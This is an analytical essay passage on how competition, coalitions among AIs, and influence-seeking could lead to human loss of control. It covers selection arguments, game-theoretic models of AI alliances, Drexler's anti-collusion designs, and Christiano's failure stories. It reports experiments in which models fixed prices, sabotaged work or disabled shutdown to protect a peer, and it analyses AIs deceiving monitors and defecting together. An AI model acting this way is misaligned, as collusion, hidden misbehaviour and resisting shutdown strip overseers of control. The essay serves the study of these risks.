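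Competition then acts on the rules that companies give their agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will generally do better and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks expects deception and power-seeking to spread in the same way. He calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to. Once AIs develop new AIs, many generations could pass within minutes, and the intentions of the first designers would soon matter little. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

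### Breeding AI like dogs

To show that none of this depends on genes, Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. If copies inherit the trait unchanged, it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is the trait, for example willingness to break rules, $w$ is the number of copies a system leaves, and a bar marks an average. The trait spreads if the systems that have more of it also leave more copies. But the equation leaves open whether rule-breakers do leave more copies, and this depends on who or what does the selecting.

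Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, build their reply on this gap. Dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions, but breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. The evolution of AI systems is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, and will usually try to weed out those that disobey.

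Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that bred AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. An AI might also understand what its breeders want and fake it. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would have a reason to do this, and that natural selection would be at work only if the selfishness built up over many generations without the designers ever correcting it. Their answer narrows the disagreement, but a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe whether natural selection or a flaw in training made it deceptive, and Christiano's stories are about training.

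The comparison with dogs also shifts the problem to the breeders, which here are AI companies. If a company can profit from an agent that discreetly breaks the law, it has a reason to breed one, and its rivals may feel forced to follow. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can produce results that no company intended, but they do not think such competition must favour selfishness.

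They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money would be very dangerous. In *Evolvable AI*, a theoretical paper from 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI that can evolve may emerge soon. Unlike animals, it could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design rather than through chance mutations. According to a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

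Control over copying is already incomplete, because anyone can run as many copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro as they can pay for. People still decide to make those copies, so this still resembles selective breeding, but with a great many breeders.

### How much a small advantage matters

If one type grows at a continuous rate $g_1$ and another at $g_2$, the ratio between them changes as

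$$\frac{x_1(t)}{x_2(t)} = \frac{x_1(0)}{x_2(0)}\, e^{(g_1 - g_2)t}.$$

Suppose the fast type grows by 10% a year and the slow type by 9.5%, and the fast type starts with 1% of the economy. It reaches half when the ratio of its holdings to the slow type's has risen from 1/99 to 1, which takes $\ln 99 / 0.005$, or about 920 years. By then the slow type would own about $10^{38}$ times as much as at the start. Growth would almost certainly hit physical limits long before that.

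This conclusion also holds in a faster economy. If the fast type doubles every month, roughly as in *The Age of Em*, and the slow type again grows 5% more slowly, the fast type reaches half in only 11 years. That still takes about 133 doublings, and the slow type still ends up with $10^{38}$ times its original wealth.

The result is different when the handicap is large. If the two types grow at 10% and 5% a year, the fast type reaches half of the total in 92 years. By then the slow type has grown only 99-fold, which no physical law prevents.

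Even then, the slow type is far richer than it was. Bostrom distinguished a type that dies out from one that survives with an ever smaller share. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the growth-minded types would use up resources that could have supported lives worth living. Like human owners in Hanson's economy, a type with a small share is comfortable only as long as property rights hold.

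### Saving now and spending later

Competition may not favour systems that only seek to grow, because an agent that cares about people can act almost exactly like one of them and spend its wealth later. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this objection to Carl Shulman in 2012 and to Christiano, who developed it a year later.

Shulman imagined two civilisations spreading through space. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other, which he called the Locusts, only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can spread at nearly full speed by waiting to create happy lives until it has reached the last galaxies within range. Its probes need to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, their rivals would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Because the universe is expanding,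 only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so this disadvantage would never have time to become significant.

Christiano explained why animals are a misleading guide to which AI systems competition would favour. Natural selection could not produce creatures that plan for distant goals, so it favoured those that directly want food, mates and status. But any planner that cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever it wants them for. Selection among good planners may therefore hardly distinguish kind ones from selfish ones.

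He later put the cost in terms of savings. Suppose people save 99% of their income on average, you save 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, your share of the economy is multiplied by

$$G^{(0.95-0.99)/0.99} = 10{,}000^{-0.0404} \approx 0.69.$$

Christiano said that the share would fall by about half, but on this formula it falls by less than a third, so his argument is somewhat stronger than he made it. You would still be about 6,900 times richer than at the start, and the 5% of your income that you spend would be worth about 345 times your entire original income. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold.

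The result depends on people saving nearly all their income. Someone who saved half her income would keep only about 1% of her original share, although she would still be about 100 times richer. At first, few people can live on 5% of their income, and those who own nothing have no capital to grow. Christiano answers, in a point similar to Bostrom's about charity, that keeping people safe and living as well as they do today would cost very little in such a rich economy.

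### When patience fails

The calculation assumes that caring about people slows growth only slightly, which may be wrong early on. If a company lets people check its AI's decisions and a rival does not, the rival may work several times as fast. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story, in which a growth-minded subculture gains enough of an advantage that others copy it. But a large handicap need not be fatal if it is brief. If one type grows at 5% a year and the other at 10% for ten years, the ratio of their sizes changes by a factor of about 1.6. The danger is greater if the fast type can use its temporary lead to take something permanently.

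Agents could take other people's property, and an agent that saves everything for later is a tempting target. Bostrom expected robbery, whether through a coup or through laws that unfairly favour the growth-minded types, to move resources towards them on balance, because they would be more productive. In an open war, however, he thought alliances would probably mix agents that value good lives with agents that do not. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, some of those that value good lives might end up safe on the winning side. He regarded this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a result that a singleton could achieve directly.

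Property law also does not protect what nobody owns yet. If whoever arrives first may keep an asteroid or a star, a small difference in speed can decide who gets it. Shulman's calculation suggests that patient colonisers would lose little in this race if they started at about the same time as the others and kept pace. If debating whether to go delayed them by a century, they could lose far more than a hundredth of a light-year.

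Patience also has to last, and Bostrom doubted that values would survive unchanged for very long, since people die and their descendants want other things. Assadi thinks AI could help here, because an AI need not age or die, and people might be able to reset it to an earlier version if its goals drift. But people might still save too little, because if a million people want there to be happy lives in the distant future, each can leave the saving to the others.

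Saving alone does not solve the problem of Bostrom's outsourcers, who give up part of their own minds. A conscious owner could let unconscious modules run her businesses and keep her own mind whole, at little extra cost. She would be in trouble only if the businesses did much better without any decisions from her and rivals who had given up such decisions could then drive her out.

### Whether humanity will choose its future

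Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition produces an outcome almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they could feed larger populations and usually won when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers died or were forced to move away or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, which is why the writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

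Hunter-gatherers could not have used Shulman's strategy. They could not multiply as fast as farmers and then return to hunting once they were safe, because the farmers' advantage came from farming. The example therefore supports the selection argument only where a way of life and its growth rate are hard to separate. It also shows that isolation can protect a slower-growing way of life. Some islanders, perhaps including those of the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach them.

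This is one of three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or such a large advantage for defence that people can safely ignore their competitors. If nothing else can prevent it, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\; P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W)\; P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C),$$

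where $W$ is a world government, $C$ is strong coordination and $D$ is a strong defensive advantage. Somebody who puts the three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% has to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. To bring this minimum down to 1%, one would need to be nearly 80% confident in each condition, even assuming that the earlier ones had failed.

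The formula is only as reliable as its premise. If caring about people slows a system's growth only very slightly, the share of such systems might barely fall before growth ends, even in a world that meets none of the three conditions perfectly. Assadi gives no probability of his own. He argues only that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake, a modest claim that seems right.

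It is less clear that anyone should try to prevent such an outcome. Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, opposes using a strong government to hold values fixed. He thinks such a civilisation might slowly rot while clinging to its inherited values, and that the policy would work only until the civilisation met another one. Assadi worries more about tyranny, and suggests that coordination among many powers may be a more promising aim than a world government.

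### The three test questions

The selection argument does not require the AIs to agree on anything, because one type can gain share without any coordination among its members. Agreements might even prevent that outcome, if they covered everyone and the parties could not cheat.

If every AI were faithful to its owner, Hendrycks's argument would be much weaker, because AIs would no longer deceive their owners to gain power. But a faithful AI would still pursue only growth if its owner wanted only growth, and it would avoid getting caught if its owner told it to. Owners who care about people would be in a much better position, since a faithful AI could save patiently for them and keep to their plans. Hanson's ems and Bostrom's uploads don't fit the question well.

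The scenario depends on competitive pressure. Without that pressure, a system that spent half its income on people would still grow more slowly than one that spent nothing on them, but it would not lose its property, customers or safety as a result.

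## How separate AIs could come to act together

Unlike selection, a coalition requires trust among its members, so most proposals for how AIs might unite are about where that trust would come from.

### A game for three players

Suppose people and two AIs, A and B, each hold a third of the world's power, and any two of them can together take everything from the third. Each cares only about its own share. Call the shares after a deal $h$, $a$ and $b$, which add up to 1. No pair has a reason to break the deal only if every pair already holds everything it could take:

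$$h + a \ge 1, \quad h + b \ge 1, \quad a + b \ge 1.$$

Adding the three conditions gives $2(h + a + b) \ge 3$, but the shares add up to 1, so the left side is 2 and no split can meet all three. For example, if everyone holds a third, A and B can plan to take half each. Before they act, people can offer A 60% to change sides, B can then offer people half, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

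This assumes that everyone keeps promises. Suppose instead that a partner keeps its promise with probability $p$ and otherwise takes everything for itself. An equal alliance is then worth $p/2$ to each member. Staying out of alliances is worth a third, as long as the others do the same, so an attack is worthwhile only if $p$ is above two thirds. If the fighting would destroy a fifth of everything, $p$ has to be above five sixths, so people in this game are fairly safe when the players don't trust each other.

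People are in trouble if the AIs trust only each other. Suppose one AI, A, thinks there is a 90% chance that another AI, B, would keep a promise and a 75% chance that people would. A promise of half of everything is then worth 0.45 to A if it comes from B and 0.375 if it comes from people, so A prefers B. People can match B by offering 60%, since $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, leaving 40% for themselves. If A's trust in people were only 50%, they would have to offer 90%, and if it were below 45%, they could not match B even by offering everything. If A trusted both equally, it would have no reason to prefer B, so an alliance between the AIs is favoured only if they can trust each other more than they can trust people.

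AIs and people may have good reason not to trust each other much. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the model of the polarity problem, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both sides would find it hard to judge each other's strength and to make binding promises. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot read an AI's reasoning from its internal workings, and AIs and people analyse information differently. Two AIs with different designs might have some of the same problems with each other.

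If two AIs together defeated people, the stronger one might then be able to take everything from the other. An AI that expects to be the weaker one has a reason to keep people around as possible allies.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

An AI might find it easiest to trust its own copies. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described superorganisms, groups of related brain emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

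Ems willing to sacrifice themselves would be much more productive, because they could be used in ways that ordinary ems would try to escape. People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, so an employer could save an em at her best moment, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also try a new teaching method on a million copies, keep the few that learned most, and delete the rest.

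Some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted and replaced by a copy. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An em who shared this view would consider being replaced by a copy saved the night before no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Other ems might see it as death but be willing to die for a cause, as soldiers are.

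Deletion would also keep the copies loyal, because an em that might change its mind over several years has little time to do so in one day. A superorganism could test one saved version in staged situations, monitor its software directly, and then staff an army or a police force with billions of copies that all want the same thing.

Superorganisms would spread through competition. In Hanson's economy, wages are close to the cost of running an em, so a modest productivity advantage is enough to price everyone else out. Unlike Hanson's contract lawyers, a superorganism could also limit its own copying to keep its prices up, without needing courts to punish people who make unauthorized copies.

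Shulman thought superorganisms would be dangerous in war too. Two countries might each be able to destroy the other by striking first, though the survivors' retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but for a superorganism it would resemble a normal day's deletions, because it could replace the dead once it had built new hardware from the spoils.

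Copying a mind does not by itself make the copies cooperate. Two copies of a selfish lawyer want the same client, and each would rather see the other deleted. Shulman's partial answer was that an em who makes two copies and cares equally about both would want them to care about each other, so she has a reason to change them before they start to compete. Size may also be limited, because the best em for each job will usually be a copy of a different person, with different values, as the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out in a 2019 discussion. A superorganism of ems therefore has to choose between loyalty and talent, while copies of an AI could perhaps learn different trades and keep the same goals. Hanson, who wrote a long reply called *Shulman On Superorgs*, read Shulman's paper as another argument for Yudkowsky's view that a single mind will soon rule the world.

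### Treaties that machines can check

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered two ways a multipolar world, such as one of several superorganisms, might still become a singleton. A second technological leap could give one power a decisive strategic advantage, or the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

A treaty is useful only if the parties expect one another to keep it. Suppose country A would beat country B in a war with 90% probability, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. Both would gain by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with B surrendering unless the die lands on ten. But if it lands on ten, A can still invade. Accepting the die would therefore raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B does better to refuse.

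Shulman proposed inspectors that the host country need not fear. Each party contributes copies to a joint team, which runs inside a program that everyone can read. The inspectors may look at anything, but they can send only short public messages, which leave no room for codes. Afterwards the program resets them to an earlier saved version, so, unlike human inspectors, they forget every secret that was not a violation.

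Treaties of this kind could stop the competition that Bostrom feared in his essay on evolution. They could also make a tyranny permanent, because the same methods would allow one incorruptible guard for every citizen. Shulman therefore wanted people to choose and shape the first ems carefully, before the ems formed a world government.

AIs that are not copies of one another would find it harder to trust each other. Early writers often imagined programs that read each other's source code. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, this fits modern AI badly, because training produces large, messy networks that even a more capable system may be unable to interpret. Human brains have billions of neurons, yet biologists still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a roundworm, which has only 302. AIs might even be worse at trust than people, who share an evolutionary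 history and have adapted to living in groups. An AI could redesign itself to be readable, but it might first have hidden something harmful elsewhere.

The same essay considers two substitutes for reading code. The AIs could jointly build a much larger system solely to judge whether promises are sincere, and watch one another while they build it. This would work only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than its enormous running costs. The AIs could also rely on intermediaries. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, then A and C can make agreements through B. If early AIs are poor at binding themselves and later ones are better, as the essay predicts, people would have some warning.

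### Merging instead of trading

Two AIs that want to cooperate could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to companies. Companies that trade with each other have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other side is hiding. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but have to deal with managers and employees who put their own interests first. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a combination of their goals, which would avoid the problem of self-interested staff.

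The simplest combination is a weighted sum. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ measure how well an outcome serves each AI, the new one maximises

$$U = \lambda U_A + (1 - \lambda) U_B,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that A has negotiated. Choosing it can be difficult. Suppose A gets three units of value from each star and B gets one, however many stars they already have. With equal weights, the merged AI would give every star to A. B would agree only to a much larger weight for its own goals, or to a fixed share of the stars. The two could build the new AI in a place they both watch and hand over their resources a little at a time, so that neither could gain much by cheating. They would still have to know what they want in a form that another system can use, and present AIs do not have their goals written down anywhere.

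*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that companies stop growing partly because large organisations are hard to run, and that AI could make them easier to run. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may misunderstand or deceive each other, and a company of 1,000 has about 500,000. If all the workers were copies of one AI that faithfully served the chief executive, they would have no reason to shirk, hide information or build up their own power, so being larger would bring mostly advantages.

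One of these advantages appears when a monopoly engine maker sells to a monopoly car maker. Suppose an engine costs 20 to make, the rest of the car costs nothing, and customers buy $100 - p$ cars at a price of $p$. If each company maximises its own profit, the engine maker charges 60, the car maker charges 80, and they sell 20 cars for a joint profit of 1,200. If they merge, they charge 60, sell 40 cars and earn 1,600, and customers are also better off because cars are cheaper. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AI should not run the whole economy. He expected some countries to notice this, nationalise everything and hand it to copies of one AI, which might be loyal to a supreme leader. Other countries would have to follow or fall behind.

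The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that this could make dictatorships more stable but doubted that it would happen everywhere. Laws already stop companies from merging, often because voters fear concentrated power. A country with a less efficient economy also does not disappear, and its voters may prefer it that way. Dai replied that such countries would have less and less say over the future. He recalled that many Western intellectuals supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might win, and admitted that this was also a warning about trusting theories like his own. His argument also does not imply that any one country would automatically take the lead. If several countries with similar AIs all centralise, there will be a few giant powers that still have to find a way to trust each other.

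### The same model everywhere

AIs may be able to act together without merging if most of them are already alike. Training an advanced model is so expensive that most companies would rather license an existing one, and those that train their own would probably copy a method that worked. Each generation of AI may also help to build the next and pass on its flaws.

On this view, either nearly all AIs are faithful or nearly none are. Similar AIs could fail together without any agreement, as they do in one of Christiano's stories. They could also find it easier to cooperate, because each can predict the others by examining itself.

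For example, suppose two AIs in separate rooms must each decide whether to report the other to the authorities. If both stay silent, each gets 3. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An AI that thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $r$ can expect $3r$ from silence and $r + 5(1-r)$ from reporting, so silence is better if $r$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither AI's choice affects the other's, and an AI that considered only the effects of its choice would report even an identical copy of itself.

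Similar design may also matter less than it seems. Companies adapt the same model to very different jobs, which could give the copies different goals. People are built alike too, and they often fight. Similarity can even cause conflict, as when two identical AIs each want to be in charge.

### Different AIs against people

Even very different AIs might ally against people if people are easier to cheat than other AIs. Yudkowsky has argued that if twenty superintelligences can all do better by cooperating, nobody should expect to trap them into betraying one another, because they would find a way to model one another's reasoning and divide the gains. People could not join the bargain because they cannot predict such minds or prove anything to them.

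*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates how AIs could form such an alliance by describing three suspects whom the police question separately. Two of them know each other well, so each can guess what alibi the other will invent. The third is a stranger whose story doesn't match, and he goes to prison, although the other two had nothing against him. If the best ways of reasoning are similar, superintelligences would know one another much better than they know people, so people would be in the stranger's position.

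The essay also makes an argument that does not depend on exotic reasoning. In its analogy, two colonial powers that hate each other arrive in the territory of a small tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one against the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two powers talk every day about borders, trade and prisoners, while the tribe gets only an occasional meeting. Each power soon knows about the offer and can outbid it with a concession elsewhere. The tribe loses because it is rarely present when the powers bargain. AIs that exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one would have the same advantage over people.

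A reader objected in a comment on the essay that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that which side local peoples picked mattered a great deal to them. The Cherokee did much better than the Pequot. If some AIs are at least partly on people's side, they might form an alliance, and only a common enemy would unite their opponents. Another reader doubted that AIs would have the opportunity to conspire, because much software handles one request at a time without knowing who sent it, and then forgets it. An AI that checks a patient's treatment plan and milliseconds later assesses a building's stability, with no memory of the patient, has little chance to negotiate. AI agents that work for days and keep notes are less limited.

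In the three-player game, more communication between AIs raises their trust in each other. People can compensate by offering more, but only up to a point. The colonial example assumes that people can no longer offer enough.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs some task. He thinks it is misleading to picture AIs as rival minds. One system might design a bridge, a second check the design for mistakes and a third estimate the cost. Together, such services could do everything a superintelligence could do, including improving AI, without any of them having plans for the world.

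He also argued that people could safely use such systems even if they did not trust any of them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and know all this, and hardest among many different systems that have opposed tasks, communicate little and make only one decision each. Engineers have good reasons to prefer the second arrangement anyway, because they get better answers from several competing proposals and find more errors with several independent critics.

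Critics are more likely to expose a dishonest answer if they decide independently. Suppose ten critics check an answer, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 80%. People also have to ensure that a single honest system can stop a plot. If any three conspirators are enough, adding systems makes a plot more likely to succeed. If each system independently has a 20% chance of being willing to join, the chance that all three in a group of three are willing is 0.8%, but the chance that at least three in a group of ten are willing is about 32%.

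Drexler accepts that some groups of AIs would collude, and that copies of one model may well be among them. He denies only that all possible groups would, so an example of a badly designed group does not refute him. He thinks researchers have neglected a promising approach because they believe collusion is inevitable, without ever properly arguing for that belief. In later work he called such arrangements "open agencies", and he restated the idea in "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" (*AI Prospects*, January 2025).

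### What his critics answer

Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that they could help design and build defences strong enough that later AIs could achieve little, whatever they planned. This depends on the defenders moving first and the defences holding. Yudkowsky also thought it unwise to make AIs watch one another for deception, because this would teach them to think about deception.

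Dai objected that separate services, each pursuing its own task, would have some of the same conflicts as employees in a large company. He argued that a single AI with one set of goals would therefore be more efficient and would improve itself faster. If he is right, Drexler's arrangement is possible, but companies that use it will fall behind those that use a single AI. Shah considered this a fair point, though he thought the main argument for services was that they are easier to build.

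Another objection is that splitting AI into services either leaves out the important part of intelligence or hides a complete and dangerous AI inside one of the services. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion sets no limit on how intelligent the parts are.

It is also unclear who would keep the systems apart. A laboratory can choose which AIs critique the others and restrict the messages they exchange. Nobody does this for the many AIs that companies connect to the internet, most of which have learned from much the same text. Drexler makes a good case that people can prevent collusion inside a system they design, but he does not show that they will prevent it outside such systems.

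### Experiments with language models

Language models can keep prices high without communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the other's past prices and was instructed to earn as much as possible for its own firm. Prices soon settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

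Agents that can write to each other sometimes form open cartels. In a simulation that Andon Labs described in February 2026, several models ran competing vending machines for a year and could email one another. The operators had told them to do whatever it took to make money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices, $2.50 for most items and $3.00 for water. It also sent them to expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself.

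*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on jobs in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown. Some models introduced errors into their work or disabled the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model. They did so more often when they had cooperated with that model before. The protected model had promised nothing in return, so this looks more like a habit learned in training than a bargain.

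In other experiments, cooperation broke down. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models in groups of agents that shared a resource, such as a fishing lake, and could ruin it by taking too much. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes let agents give away money that was worth twice as much to the recipient, and passed the most successful agents' strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, while groups of GPT-4o did not. More reasoning does not necessarily help. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, often left others to pay for a common project, while some simpler models contributed reliably.

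These results provide little evidence about whether a coalition against people would last. Price-fixing is an easy case, because members quickly detect cheating and all of them profit in every round. Members of a coalition that had taken over the world would have much more to gain by cheating, and they might need to do it only once, with no later round in which the others could punish them. None of the experiments tests anything close to this, and the older ones used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the results make it hard to believe that AIs will always compete when people want them to, or that they will automatically side with one another.

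### What a coalition needs

A coalition requires some agreement between AIs, but near-identical models could act alike without any. If every AI were faithful to its owner, there would also be no alliance against people. Dai's giant company would still be possible, because it works best with faithful AIs, and the danger would then come from the person they obey. Owners could also order their AIs to form a cartel.

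Competitive pressure matters less here than in the two earlier scenarios. AIs that wanted power would have a reason to share it among themselves even if no company or country were in a hurry. But without competition, superorganisms would have no rivals to price out, a country could refuse to hand its economy to one AI without falling behind, and people would have time to build the divided systems Drexler recommends.

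## Christiano's stories of measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AIs could also turn against people at the same moment without any agreement among them. In Christiano's scenario, AI already runs much of the economy, the police and the army before anything goes badly wrong. He did not expect a single AI to take the world by surprise. In Part I, people slowly lose control because AI is better at improving numbers than at achieving what the numbers stand for. Part II is about systems that behave well only as long as this gains them influence. Both parts assume that nobody has learned how to make AI faithful.

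### Improving what people can measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would make society better is harder, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, is trial and error on a huge scale. Christiano therefore expects it to help a great deal with persuading people, reducing reported crime and raising wealth on paper, but much less with finding the truth, preventing crime or keeping real control of resources.

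At first, a measure and the real goal usually improve together. This stops when cheating becomes the more effective way to improve the measure. As an invented example, suppose an hour of patrolling prevents one crime, and an hour spent talking victims out of complaining removes half a crime from the records. A system that minimises reported crime sends everyone on patrol. If it becomes persuasive enough that an hour of talking removes two crimes from the records, it stops patrolling. Real crime then rises, even though reported crime falls faster than before.

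Christiano expects the same to happen throughout society. Companies would eventually make their profits mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Lawmakers would pass laws that only seem to solve problems. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

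Clarke's (2020) *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* gives a similar example that doesn't involve AI. American police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, which influences officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers also began to omit or misreport crimes. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that crime had really fallen by about 40%.

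People can respond by choosing better measures, such as counting hospital admissions as well as police reports. Christiano thinks this would work for a while. But once the world is too complicated for people to understand, they will need AI to design the measures, and they will have to judge its designs by some further measure, such as public satisfaction. By then, millions of systems may be pursuing goals that real reform would hinder, and together they would oppose it.

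People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a time, and experts could reasonably argue that the AIs' goals were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some countries might slow down anyway, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

History gives some reason to doubt this story. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that since the Industrial Revolution people have relied on more measures and pursued them harder, yet life has mostly got better. That is a good reason not to expect disaster from measurement alone. But during that time some people understood the work and could notice when the numbers were wrong, and Christiano expects this to change.

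### What could make the loss permanent

Clarke found that Christiano had not made clear in Part I why people could not change course later, or how bad the resulting world would be.

Clarke suggested five obstacles to changing course. A police chief who gives up a cheap but biased program for predicting crime may miss the targets her career depends on. Companies that profit from the current measures can lobby against reform. People may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since every number is improving. They may depend on AI as they now depend on electricity, especially if the schools that trained human doctors and lawyers have closed. And the AIs may resist, because losing influence would lower their scores.

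The closest precedent Clarke found was the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had a strong reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. Once the settlers were strong enough, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and fought wars.

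Rohin Shah thought this example fitted surprisingly well. It may fit Part II better than Part I, because the settlers had long-term plans of their own. An AI police service that only tries to minimise complaints before the end of the day has no such plans. Clarke expected it to cause only small-scale mischief, such as giving better protection to people who don't complain. So Part I leads more easily to a permanent loss if the AIs pursue their measures over years.

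It is even less clear how bad that loss would be. Clarke's possibilities ranged from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the measures often enough to get much of what they value. Christiano seems to have meant something in between, in which human values are one rather weak influence among many.

### Systems that seek influence

Training tries out a huge number of ways to make decisions and keeps those that score well. Suppose it produces two accounting systems, one whose goal is to keep accurate accounts and another whose goal is to have as many companies as possible depend on it. The second also keeps accurate accounts, because mistakes would get it replaced. Both get the same score, so engineers can't use the score as a reason to prefer the honest one.

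Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals give a capable system a reason to seek influence, and only a few match what its designers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear unless someone made a special effort to prevent them.

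Influence-seeking systems would be difficult to remove. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Punishing bad behaviour has a similar weakness, as Christiano explained in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. If an AI disables a server and engineers punish it, it may learn not to do such things, or it may learn to do them only when nobody will find out. Either lesson would let it avoid punishment, and Christiano could not tell which one an AI would learn. Engineers who correct every small failure might end up with systems that misbehave only on a scale too large to correct. Once AIs are more sophisticated than people, other AIs will have to do most of the monitoring, and some of those may seek influence too.

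For a long time, influence-seeking systems would mostly gain influence by being useful, such as by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Such failures could warn people, but if people handle the small ones well, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to pay for a thorough solution.

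### Defecting without a plot

A system that rebels alone will usually lose, because people and other AIs can stop it. It has a better chance during what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which so many systems fail at once that people cannot recover. He expects such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems would break down because conditions no longer resembled their training, and influence-seeking systems would add to the failure because good behaviour no longer gained them influence.

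To see why they need no agreement, let $p$ be the probability that people lose control. Suppose a system gets $b$ if it stays loyal and people recover, $G$ if it defects and people lose control, and nothing if it ends up on the losing side. Then it does better to defect if

$$pG > (1-p)\,b.$$

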